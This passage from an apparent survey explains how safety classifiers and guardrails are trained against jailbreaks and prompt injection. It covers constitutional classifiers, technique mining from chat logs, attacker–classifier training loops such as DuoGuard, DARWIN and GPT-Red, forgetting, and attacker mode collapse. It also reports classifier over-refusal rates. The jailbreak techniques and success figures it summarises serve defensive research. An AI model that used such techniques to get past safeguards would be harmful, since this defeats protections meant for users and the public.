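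The 44% refusal rate makes the result much harder to interpret. A classifier that blocks nearly half of ordinary traffic will also block many attacks it has learned nothing specific about, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the training data from that of a very cautious threshold. They later trained improved classifiers for the same subject, which refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and did better on a sample of the participants' prompts. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody in the programme had attacked the improved classifiers.

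In the automated test, smaller classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues took attack techniques from published work and their own red teaming, combined them with transformations such as ciphers and translation, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training, including some they had designed specifically to get past classifiers.

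The guarded system needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded one. Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025) reports that 4.4% of 10,000 generated prompts still succeeded, so the figure of over 95% may come from a larger set than the 5,681. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the extra refusals were concentrated in the subjects closest to the forbidden one. In real conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of prompts that the model would have answered, and their false positive rate was 26% on a set of very hard chemistry questions.

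The 95% figure is good evidence that the training helped against techniques it did not include, but it probably overstates how much. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, and the test attempts apparently came from the same dataset. The attempts were also new only to the input classifier, because a harmful answer often looks much the same whichever technique produced it. The output classifier caught more of the held-out attacks than of the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the unfamiliar techniques also made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

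An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and no single transformation in the test obtained answers to all ten questions, but a low success rate on fixed prompts is weak evidence of how often a persistent attacker would fail.

Anthropic tested that in February 2025 with a week-long public demonstration, in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. An automated grader guided participants, which real attackers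 would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak in the company's "bug bounty program", which probably refers to this demonstration, since the original programme produced none. The successor system that Cunningham and colleagues describe refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

### Which training data made the difference

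Sharma and colleagues' classifiers caught more attacks at the same false positive rate when the team used more training data, larger classifiers or more kinds of transformation. The benefit from transformations suggests that the variety of the training data matters as well as the amount, although that comparison used only a quarter of the data.

In one experiment, adding examples generated from the harmless rules to the general pool of harmless text improved robustness by over 40%. This makes sense when the false positive rate is fixed. If the classifier learns to give ordinary chemistry low scores, the operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without blocking more ordinary chemistry. Each of the three groups of harmless examples contributed to the improvement, including the harmful requests on other subjects.

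Developers of newer guard models also use this kind of contrast. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), 74 open language models wrote pairs of similar-looking training examples, one risky and one harmless. A classifier cannot tell the two apart by topic or vocabulary alone.

The evidence on automated red teaming is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that it improved the prototype, but they left it out of the later version because the harmless questions that came with the attacks were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. The classifiers behind the 95% figure therefore learned from rules and transformations, not from automated red-teaming attacks. The result supports training on synthetic text that imitates known attacks, but it is much weaker evidence for repeatedly using an attacker to find failures and retraining on them.

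### Mining techniques from real conversations

The generator still needs techniques to imitate, and Anthropic's researchers got many of theirs from published work and internal testing. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked instead at what ordinary users had tried. They took single-turn conversations from two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, where OpenAI's moderation system had flagged the prompt or the response. They then gave the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept those whose answers the guard model LLAMA-GUARD classified as harmful, about 16,850 in total.

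The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and described 35 techniques by hand. GPT-4 then separated each prompt's request from the techniques used to disguise it, and named and defined any technique not on the list. It found 105,438 instances of the techniques, more than six per prompt on average. The researchers grouped similar definitions into 5,688 clusters, some of which cover disguising a request with humour or a content warning.

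The number of clusters is only a rough count of techniques, because GPT-4 may have described one technique in several ways, and a finer or coarser grouping would have changed the total. LMSYS-Chat-1M produced 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, while the two together produced 5,688, so they shared only about 740. Because the overlap was so small, a third log would probably have added many more clusters.

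To generate an attack, a program picks several techniques at random and tells a language model to use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two filters remove rewrites that have changed the subject or become too mild. The 5,688 clusters of techniques allow about 16 million pairs, plus larger combinations. Jiang and colleagues compared this recombination method with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its attack after seeing the target's response. Against GPT-4, recombination found a successful attack for 80% of requests and PAIR for 79%. The researchers then gave each method 30 attempts and averaged its success rates at finding one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks. The average was 60% for recombination and 45% for PAIR. However, attacks counted as distinct if their textual similarity was low enough, so two of them could still rely on the same technique.

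The same process produced WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains 50,050 direct harmful requests and as many harmless ones that resemble them, plus 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 harmless prompts in similar disguises. Jiang and colleagues trained a chat model, not a classifier, on different subsets of it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of disguised harmless requests that the model refused.

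| Safety data added | Direct requests | Disguised as in WildJailbreak | Other human-written jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |

The model had to be trained on disguised requests to resist them, because training on direct requests did little. When trained without harmless examples, it refused over half of the harmless disguised requests, which suggests that it had learned to react to the disguise itself. This version was also much weaker against the other human-written jailbreaks than the model trained on all four kinds of examples. Even against that model, jailbreaks from other sources succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 1.7% for attacks generated by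 the same process as its training attacks.

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on attacks made in this way affects a safety classifier. Removing the attacks and the matching harmless prompts from the training set lowered the classifier's F1 score on disguised prompts from 85.5 to 77.1. But those test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, and the average F1 score across five public collections fell by only 1.5 points.

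### What each source of techniques can supply

Rao and colleagues also trained a version without any prompts taken directly from real conversations. These made up only 1,888 of the 86,759 training items, but removing them lowered the F1 score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, and by less than one point on the generated disguised prompts. The real prompts therefore taught the classifier something that tens of thousands of generated examples did not, perhaps how people phrase requests. Jiang and colleagues caution that their generated prompts do not fully resemble what users write and may carry the style of the models that wrote them.

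Real conversations can also reveal techniques and uses that no developer has thought of. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after responding. They report that since June 2026 these checks have revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and have helped improve the company's other classifiers. This is evidence that attacks on deployed systems include kinds that are missing from the developers' own collections.

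But a log contains only what its users have already tried, and researchers can mine only the attacks they recognise. WildTeaming started from conversations that one moderation system had flagged and kept those that a guard model judged harmful. Checking responses as well as prompts recovered some disguised requests, but an attack whose purpose neither system detected would never have reached the list, and those are the attacks a new classifier most needs in its training data. Public chat logs probably also contain few serious attempts to build weapons, so they may be a poor guide to how a determined expert would try to build one.

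A developer can apply a published technique to any forbidden subject without waiting for someone to try it there, and can use the technique's description to generate thousands of labelled variations. But the resulting collection depends on what researchers have noticed and chosen to write down. Internal testing, unlike logs or lists of published techniques, allows paid attackers to respond to the particular classifier they are testing. However, Redwood's contractors settled on a handful of strategies once those began to work.

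Language models can write many attacks based on techniques from any of these sources, but a model prompted with known techniques mostly produces variations on them. Its attacks may differ in wording, language and subject, and may combine familiar techniques in new ways. Nothing in the prompt directs it towards techniques that nobody has described. It may occasionally invent one, but the earlier experiments by Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, in which programs mostly produced familiar types of toxic comment, suggest that it rarely will without additional pressure. A developer can supply some of that pressure by training the attacking model as well as the classifier.

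Even known techniques are hard to cover fully, because a classifier trained on some versions of a technique may miss others. The successful participants in Anthropic's demonstration used ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and instructions planted in the prompt. Researchers knew about all of these, and Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifiers to block attempts to set up coded communication.

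Developers can often block a specific, reported jailbreak technique quite thoroughly. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier stopped one such technique in over 99% of cases. Classifiers can perform far worse on prompts their developers have not seen, as Qwen3Guard-8B did in Young's comparison, though Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

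A system that automates almost everything else still has the same dependence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor has updated mainly through an automated process since April 2026. For each new jailbreak technique, language models extract rewriting rules from a description and at least 30 examples, then apply the rules to harmful and harmless requests to produce about 4,000 training samples. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. The system can flag unfamiliar subjects in live traffic by measuring how far conversations are from its training data, but Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques too unreliable. Sangfor's security team still collects new techniques from customers, internal exercises,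 research papers and online forums, and an update begins only after the team has found and described one.

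## Training an attacker and a classifier in turns

A developer who trains the attacking model as well as the classifier depends less on techniques that people have already described. The developer rewards the attacker for text that the current classifier misclassifies, then retrains the classifier on those mistakes. The attacker then has to look for new techniques, as human attackers did in earlier projects.

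In each round, the attacker normally rewrites a batch of labelled texts, and the current classifier scores the rewrites. Another model removes any rewrite that no longer fits its label. The developer then trains the attacker to produce more rewrites like those that fooled the classifier, and trains the classifier on the rewrites with their correct labels. Nobody has to write or label anything once the loop is running, so a developer can run many more rounds than Redwood's three. Unlike in the sampled objective given earlier, the attacker $A$ now depends on the classifier's parameters $\theta$, which brings the samples closer to the worst case in Mądry and colleagues' objective.

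### DuoGuard: the loop as a game

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, wrote the loop down as a game between two players and used it to train DuoGuard, a small multilingual safety classifier. The generator takes a text $x$ with label $y$ and writes a new text $\tilde x$, in a chosen language, that should have the same label. The classifier gives the correct label a probability $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)$, and the generator's reward is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)$. This is 0 when the classifier is certain and right, and about 4.6 when it gives the correct label a 1% chance. The classifier tries to minimise the same quantity:

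$$\min_{p_\theta}\,\max_{p_\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the distribution of texts that the generator writes, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution it started with. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $p_\phi$ has moved from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty discourages the generator from drifting into gibberish that happens to confuse the classifier. The generator earns a reward both for harmful text that the classifier misses and for harmless text that it flags.

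For a given classifier, the generator's best reply has a simple form:

$$p_\phi(\tilde x\mid x,y)\;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x\mid x,y)\cdot p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a text whose correct label the classifier gives a 1% probability becomes 100 times as likely, relative to a text that the classifier labels correctly with certainty. With $\beta = 10$, it becomes only 1.6 times as likely. The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so a text that the starting model would almost never write usually stays rare, even if the classifier gives its correct label a very low probability.

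### What the convergence theorem proves

Deng and colleagues prove two things about this game. First, it has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem. Second, if $\beta$ is large enough and each player keeps switching to its best reply to the other's last move, the pair converges to the equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor every two moves. The proof shows that this factor is at most

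$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}}$$

which has to be below 1. The proof assumes a finite number of possible texts. It also assumes that the generator writes each of them with at least some overall probability $\alpha$, that the classifier never gives either label a probability below $\gamma$, and that a normalising term in the generator's formula is at least $\delta$.

These conditions are much stricter than they look. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so with $N$ texts, $\alpha$ is at most $1/N$. There are two labels, so $\gamma$ is at most one half. The bound then requires $\beta$ to be greater than $8N$, and $N$ is astronomically large even for single sentences. With such a large $\beta$, the exponent in the generator's formula is practically zero, and the generator writes almost exactly what its starting model would have written. The theorem therefore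 guarantees convergence only for an attacker that barely learns from the classifier. The game may also converge at the moderate values of $\beta$ that people use in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

The proof also assumes that each player can choose any probability for any text independently, but a neural network that changes its score for one text also changes its scores for many others. Real training uses samples and approximate updates, so neither player finds its exact best reply. A human attacker has no reference model to stay close to and needs only one success rather than a high average reward. Deng and colleagues describe the classifier at equilibrium as doing its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. However, it is only the best on average against this particular generator, and it could still perform poorly on texts the generator seldom writes.

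The practical algorithm differs from the theory. The generator writes eight rewrites of each seed text, and an untrained copy of it discards those whose apparent harmfulness doesn't match the label. The researchers add the rewrites that the classifier misclassifies to a growing training set, then retrain the classifier from scratch on the whole set. They train the generator on pairs of rewrites, with the one the classifier misclassified as the preferred example.

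DuoGuard, which has half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 74.9 on six English collections, compared with 63.4 for the much larger LlamaGuard3, although it did worse on two of them. The seed texts included the training portions of some of the same collections, so this comparison gives little evidence of what the loop contributed. The changes between rounds are more informative, with the biggest improvements in Spanish and German. The seed data was 81% English, but only 13% of the text added in the first round was English. The loop had found languages that the training data covered poorly, which is useful but is weak evidence about unfamiliar attack techniques.

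Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, adapted the method for a Chinese classifier and reported F1 scores for each stage:

| Classifier size | Seed data only | With rewrites from the untrained generator | With rewrites from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 63.80 | 77.43 | 82.72 |
| 8 billion parameters | 78.87 | 84.42 | 89.77 |

At least half of each improvement came before the generator had learned anything from the classifier. When the researchers trained the generator with the standard preference method instead of their modified version, the second round lowered the smaller classifier's score from 77.43 to 72.57. The test set came from much the same process as the training set, so all of these scores may overstate how well the method works.

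### DARWIN's growing pool of strategies

In Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, the attacker improves without any change to its weights. It consists of a pool of written strategies $S_t$, which an ordinary language model applies to prompts, and a table $T_t$ of preferences for which strategy to try after another has failed. Each round updates the attacker and then the classifier:

$$A_{t+1} = \big(S_t \cup \Delta S_t,\; \mathrm{Update}(T_t, F_t)\big)$$

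$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\, L\big(\theta;\, \mathrm{Attack}(A_{t+1}, G_{\theta_t})\big)$$

$\Delta S_t$ is the set of new strategies, $F_t$ is the record of recent successes and failures, and $G_{\theta_t}$ is the current classifier. The attacker generates examples against $G_{\theta_t}$, and the next classifier starts from the weights of $G_{\theta_t}$ and trains on those examples.

New strategies come from public sources, from recombining and altering old ones, and from revising those that failed. A program discards any that closely resemble a strategy already in the pool. It tests the rest on a small open chat model and keeps those that succeed at least 80% of the time. This process expanded the pool from 50 strategies to 200. The test may exclude strategies that would fool the classifier but that the chat model refuses or fails to understand.

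To make training examples, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless prompts. It makes up to 20 attempts on each prompt and stops at the first one that the classifier mislabels. If none succeeds, it keeps the last. Another model checks that the disguised prompt still asks for the same thing and deserves the same label. The classifier then trains on the disguised prompt $\tilde x$ and the plain prompt $x$ together:

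$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(G_\theta(\tilde x), y)\,] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}(G_\theta(x), y)\,]$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is 1. The second term is meant to keep the classifier from getting worse at plain prompts while it learns to classify disguised ones.

Each of the 20 rounds used only 500 examples, made up of 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the plain versions of both. Over the whole run, that came to 500 disguised harmful prompts, or two or three for every strategy in the final pool. But Qi and colleagues started with a capable classifier, Qwen3Guard-8B, which already caught an average of 84.7% of the harmful prompts in nine test collections.

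The final classifier caught 95.0%. The researchers also trained four others with the same attack budget and number of examples:

| Source of the training attacks | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Growing pool, with feedback from the classifier | 95.0% |
| Fixed attacker with 200 strategies, attacking the current classifier | 92.5% |
| Growing pool, without feedback from the classifier | 91.7% |
| Fixed attacker with 100 strategies, attacking the current classifier | 90.3% |
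| Fixed dataset from the final 200-strategy attacker | 89.6% |

Training on the fixed dataset, without a loop, raised recall by 4.9 points, about half of the 10.3-point improvement over Qwen3Guard. Letting the attacker aim the same 200 strategies at the current classifier added another 2.9 points. Feedback from the classifier also mattered for growing the pool, and removing it lowered recall by 3.3 points. Qi and colleagues list only one random seed, so the smaller gaps in the table could be noise.

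They also saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages and ran every attacker against every classifier. Later attackers did better against earlier classifiers. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of goals against the classifier from the 50-strategy stage. Later classifiers were harder for earlier attackers to beat, so the classifier had kept much of what it had learned.

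In the more demanding test, Qi and colleagues held out whole attack families, separated by how they work rather than by wording, and applied 30 strategies from them to 100 harmful requests. The classifier from the 50-strategy stage let through 54% of the resulting prompts, and the final classifier let through 26%. The final figure was 38% without feedback from the classifier and 49% with the pool fixed at 50 strategies. Training on some techniques therefore helped against others, but continued training on the same 50 strategies helped very little.

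The final classifier still treated the remaining 26% of these disguised harmful prompts as harmless. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show how the failures were spread across the 30 strategies. If each strategy worked about a quarter of the time, an attacker would need a few tries. If eight of them always worked and the others never did, the average would be almost the same, but anyone who found one of those eight would succeed every time. The researchers generated the prompts once and didn't adapt them to the classifier, so a persistent attacker would probably do better than 26%. The figure also covers only strategies that the researchers already knew about, so it doesn't estimate how much of the vulnerability space remains.

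Results for other models show how much adaptation can matter. YuFeng-XGuard, another guard model, caught 89.0% of harmful prompts in the nine fixed collections, but DARWIN's attacker, with up to 60 queries per goal, got past it on 99.2% of the goals in one standard collection. Two earlier projects had each trained an attacker and a defender together, but training against one attacker gave the four chat models tested from those projects little protection from DARWIN's stronger one, which succeeded on 92 to 100% of goals.

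DARWIN's disguised harmless prompts turned out to be essential. The table shows how often the classifier blocked harmless text when Qi and colleagues left some of it out of training:

| Harmless prompts in training | Everyday practical questions blocked | Harmless requests resembling harmful ones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and disguised | 1.2% | 20% |
| Plain only | 18.5% | 41% |
| None | 41.8% | 75% |

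Recall on harmful prompts rose in both reduced versions, and Qi and colleagues attribute the increase to more cautious filtering. Even the full version blocked a fifth of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, although YuFeng-XGuard blocked twice as many.

### GPT-Red and self-play

In self-play, an attacker and a defender train against each other at the same time. OpenAI used it on a very large scale to protect language models from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. (Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely.)

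In each episode, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting the agent to leak data, and control over one piece of the material the agent will read. It can try out attacks on the defender before submitting one. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. In many of these tasks, a program can check whether the attack worked, so the loop partly avoids the disputes over labels that Redwood had.

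During training, the attacker succeeded more often when it found a new strategy and less often when the defender learned to resist it. In smaller controlled experiments, defenders trained this way improved faster on held-out tests and ended up more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn. Both sides had to be trained, because attackers that trained alone became good at beating the defender they had trained against but were worse against others.

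Training against a single defender caused a different problem. The attacker often went into mode collapse, narrowing to a few techniques that already worked, because one reliable technique earns as much reward as ten. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single technique works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. After training an attacker on nine fixed defenders, they replayed the attacks it had found for each against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

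OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. To test how far the protection extended, the researchers ranked a set of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding, where the model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case. Some of the attacks that appeared to succeed may be grading errors.

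In another test, GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios that neither had trained on, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This rate is much lower partly because it counts every attempt, while at least some of the other tests used attacks selected for their strength. The attacker was also familiar, since GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from a public competition in 2025 too, but people had written those to attack earlier models. GPT-Red had found more working attacks in that competition's scenarios than people had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

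These results apply only partly to safety classifiers. A model defending itself against prompt injection can learn the fairly general rule of ignoring instructions from untrusted sources. A classifier has no equivalent rule and must recognise harmful meaning in whatever form it takes. GPT-Red also had less training on getting models to give prohibited answers, the kind of attack safety classifiers mostly face.

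### Forgetting and cycling

Retraining a classifier on the newest attacks can undo what it learned from older ones. Each update changes weights that the earlier learning depended on, and if the new batch contains no examples of an old technique, the loss doesn't measure how much worse the classifier has become at detecting it. This forgetting can lead to cycling, in which the attacker returns to the old technique, the classifier relearns it and forgets the newer one, and the process repeats without lasting progress.

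A developer can easily mistake cycling for progress. As an invented example, suppose there are two attack techniques, and a classifier retrained on either one misses 10% of that technique's attacks and 60% of the other's. A developer who alternates between them and measures only the latest technique sees its success rate fall from 60% to 10% in every round. But the other technique still succeeds 60% of the time, however many rounds the developer runs.

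Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, propose a measure of forgetting for chat models. They take the set $H_{t_0}$ of attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$ and replay them at a later step $t$:

$$F(t_0,t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\,\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\,\big]$$

$\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the attack success rate of $x$ against the defender at step $t$, and forgetting has occurred if $F$ exceeds a small tolerance. This test is lenient because the attacks in $H_{t_0}$ had just worked, so a defender that learns to resist them and later becomes fully vulnerable again scores about zero. A classifier with a fixed threshold normally gives the same verdict on the same text each time, so $\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)$ is 1 for every attack in the set and $F$ can never be positive. A better test for a classifier would compare the later success rate with the rate just after the retraining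 that followed $t_0$.

Yu and colleagues argue that the defender's forgetting and the attacker's mode collapse reinforce each other. An attacker that uses only a few techniques trains the defender only against those, and the narrowly trained defender then pushes the attacker back towards the same techniques. Their method therefore rewards the attacker for variety and replays old attacks when training the defender.

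Replay means mixing old attacks into each new training batch. The simplest version is DuoGuard's, which keeps every past mistake and retrains from scratch, so no later batch can overwrite an earlier one. The cost rises as the collection grows, which gives developers a reason to select. Yu and colleagues record how often each stored attack has succeeded, $s$, and failed, $f$, and estimate its current danger as

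$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

At the start of every round they multiply both counts by a number slightly below 1, because evidence about an earlier defender becomes less relevant as the defender changes. They then choose attacks at random, favouring those with a high estimated danger or few trials. They remove an attack from the pool once it has enough trials and its estimated danger falls below 0.45. At the default settings, a new attack meets both conditions if it fails one replay in each of the next two rounds. Removing attacks keeps the pool small, but the defender may later become vulnerable again to an attack that is no longer replayed.

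For prompt injection, *COPA* (2026) describes a different selection method that keeps a separate store for each attack variant, so that a common variant cannot crowd out a rare one. The method gives priority to the examples that the defender currently handles worst, and it updates its stored measurements as the defender changes. DARWIN has no store of old examples, but old strategies stay in its pool and can keep producing new ones, which may explain why its later classifiers still resisted earlier attackers.

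A developer can also keep old opponents. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, trained a guardrail that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes. It is a language model following written guidance, and the loop revises the guidance and leaves the model's weights alone. The attacker has written guidance of its own. The researchers save every version of both and record in a matrix $M$ how often attacker $i$ succeeds against guardrail $j$. They then choose the mixture of attackers that does best against the guardrails' strongest reply:

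$$x^\star \in \arg\max_x\, \min_y\; x^{\top} M\, y$$

The entries of $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of picking each attacker and each guardrail. In the invented example above, the solution uses the two techniques equally often, so the classifier cannot do well by forgetting either. Man and colleagues add a small chance of drawing any saved version, in case an old weakness has reopened. When they trained only against the latest opponent, the attack success rate on new tasks was 36.2%, compared with 31.1% for the full method. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be luck.

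### When later rounds stop helping

FORK's gains came in the first two rounds of updates. Man and colleagues updated the attacker and the guardrail four times each, then ran every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. Averaged over the attackers, the attack success rate was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. The last two updates didn't lower the average further, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The researchers deployed the guardrail from the second update.

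These figures come from the same 65 pairs of tasks that the loop trained on, so they may not match performance on new tasks. One pair accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. Each later update of the attacker raised its success rate against the current guardrail by 1.6 to 4.7 points, or one to three pairs. No version of the attacker was the best against every guardrail, which is some evidence that the old versions were worth keeping.

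On new tasks, most of the protection came from the guardrail's initial instructions rather than the training loop. With one of the agents tested, attacks succeeded on 95.0% of goals without a guardrail, 39.3% with the initial guardrail and 31.1% after training. A guardrail with no learned guidance that gave the same fixed message at every rejection did slightly better, at 30.3%, because the attacker could learn nothing from its messages. The training loop mainly let the guardrail explain its rejections with little loss of security, so the agent completed more legitimate tasks.

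It is unclear how far this plateau applies to other systems. FORK's guardrail could improve only as much as written guidance allowed, and it had few tasks to learn from. DuoGuard and the smaller CHILLGuard classifier also improved most in the first round, but neither project ran enough rounds to show a plateau. DARWIN's pass rate on held-out families was much lower at the end of training than at the 50-strategy stage, and OpenAI's defenders improved fairly steadily. Both loops had a continuing source of variety, with new strategies in DARWIN and a broad range of training scenarios in OpenAI's loop. That may be why they kept improving, although the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

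A plateau is also hard to interpret because a loop can train only on the failures it detects. Ming and colleagues describe this problem in two other self-updating guardrails. One uses a second classifier to find gaps, so it never trains on attacks that both classifiers miss. The other adapts only when a text looks unusual, so harmful text that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. A trained attacker causes a similar problem when it stops exploring. Its success rate levels off at a low value whether the classifier has become robust in general or only to the techniques the attacker still uses.

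## Making an attacker produce different kinds of attack

To keep an attacker exploring, developers can reward it for variety as well as success. But then they have to define when two attacks are different, and attackers often satisfy the definition without using a new technique. Most of the experiments target chat models rather than safety classifiers, but the attacker's incentives are the same.

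### Why rewarding success narrows the attacks

Because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, a technique with a small advantage can crowd out the rest. Suppose an attacker knows two techniques: A, which works 60% of the time, and B, which works 50% of the time. It starts by using them equally often, and after each round it adjusts their shares in proportion to their successes. If $p_t$ is A's share in round $t$, then

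$$p_{t+1} = \frac{0.6\,p_t}{0.6\,p_t + 0.5\,(1-p_t)}$$

and the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 every round.

| Rounds completed | Share of A | Share of B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 59.7% |

After 20 rounds, technique B still works half the time, but a classifier trained on the attacker's output gets almost no examples of it. Abandoning B has raised the attacker's success rate by less than five percentage points. Even if techniques A and B worked equally well, chance could lead the attacker to abandon B, because a lucky streak for A would raise A's share of the attacks and nothing would bring it back down. Retraining the classifier on A would make B the better choice, but the attacker can discover this only if it still tries B.

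Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that even an attacker that keeps some randomness can keep repeating a few old attacks. Neither the reward for success nor the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model encourages new attacks. They found that a larger penalty made the attacks more varied but much less effective, because the starting model was not good at attacking.

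Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much the variety of an attacker's attacks fell in three training runs. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful goal, earned 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and learned to favour attacks that did better than their group's average. Tava retrained the target, a small chat model, after every second update of the attacker. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen by 37 to 39%, while the success rate of first attempts against the original chat model had risen from at most 4% to between 58 and 85%. Part of the fall came from the attacks getting longer, since longer attacks tended to have closer embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the fall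 was 28 to 32%.

The mix of techniques changed as well. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions accounted for none of the 20 successes before training, 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But the runs ended quite differently. In one, this family accounted for 79% of successes, while in another, four families each accounted for between 17 and 32%. The embedding distance fell by almost the same amount in both runs, which suggests that it is a poor guide to how many techniques an attacker uses. (A program assigned the families by comparing embeddings, and nobody checked them by hand.)

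Training doesn't always narrow an attacker's range of attacks this much. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from an untrained model were only slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks.

### A grid with one attack in each cell

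One remedy is to stop attacks of different kinds from competing with each other. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten harmful topics by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and two attacks count as different if they belong in different cells.

At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's topic and then its style. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the one the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt that led to the less safe answer stays in the cell. Reusing old prompts helps because a prompt that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about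 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded.

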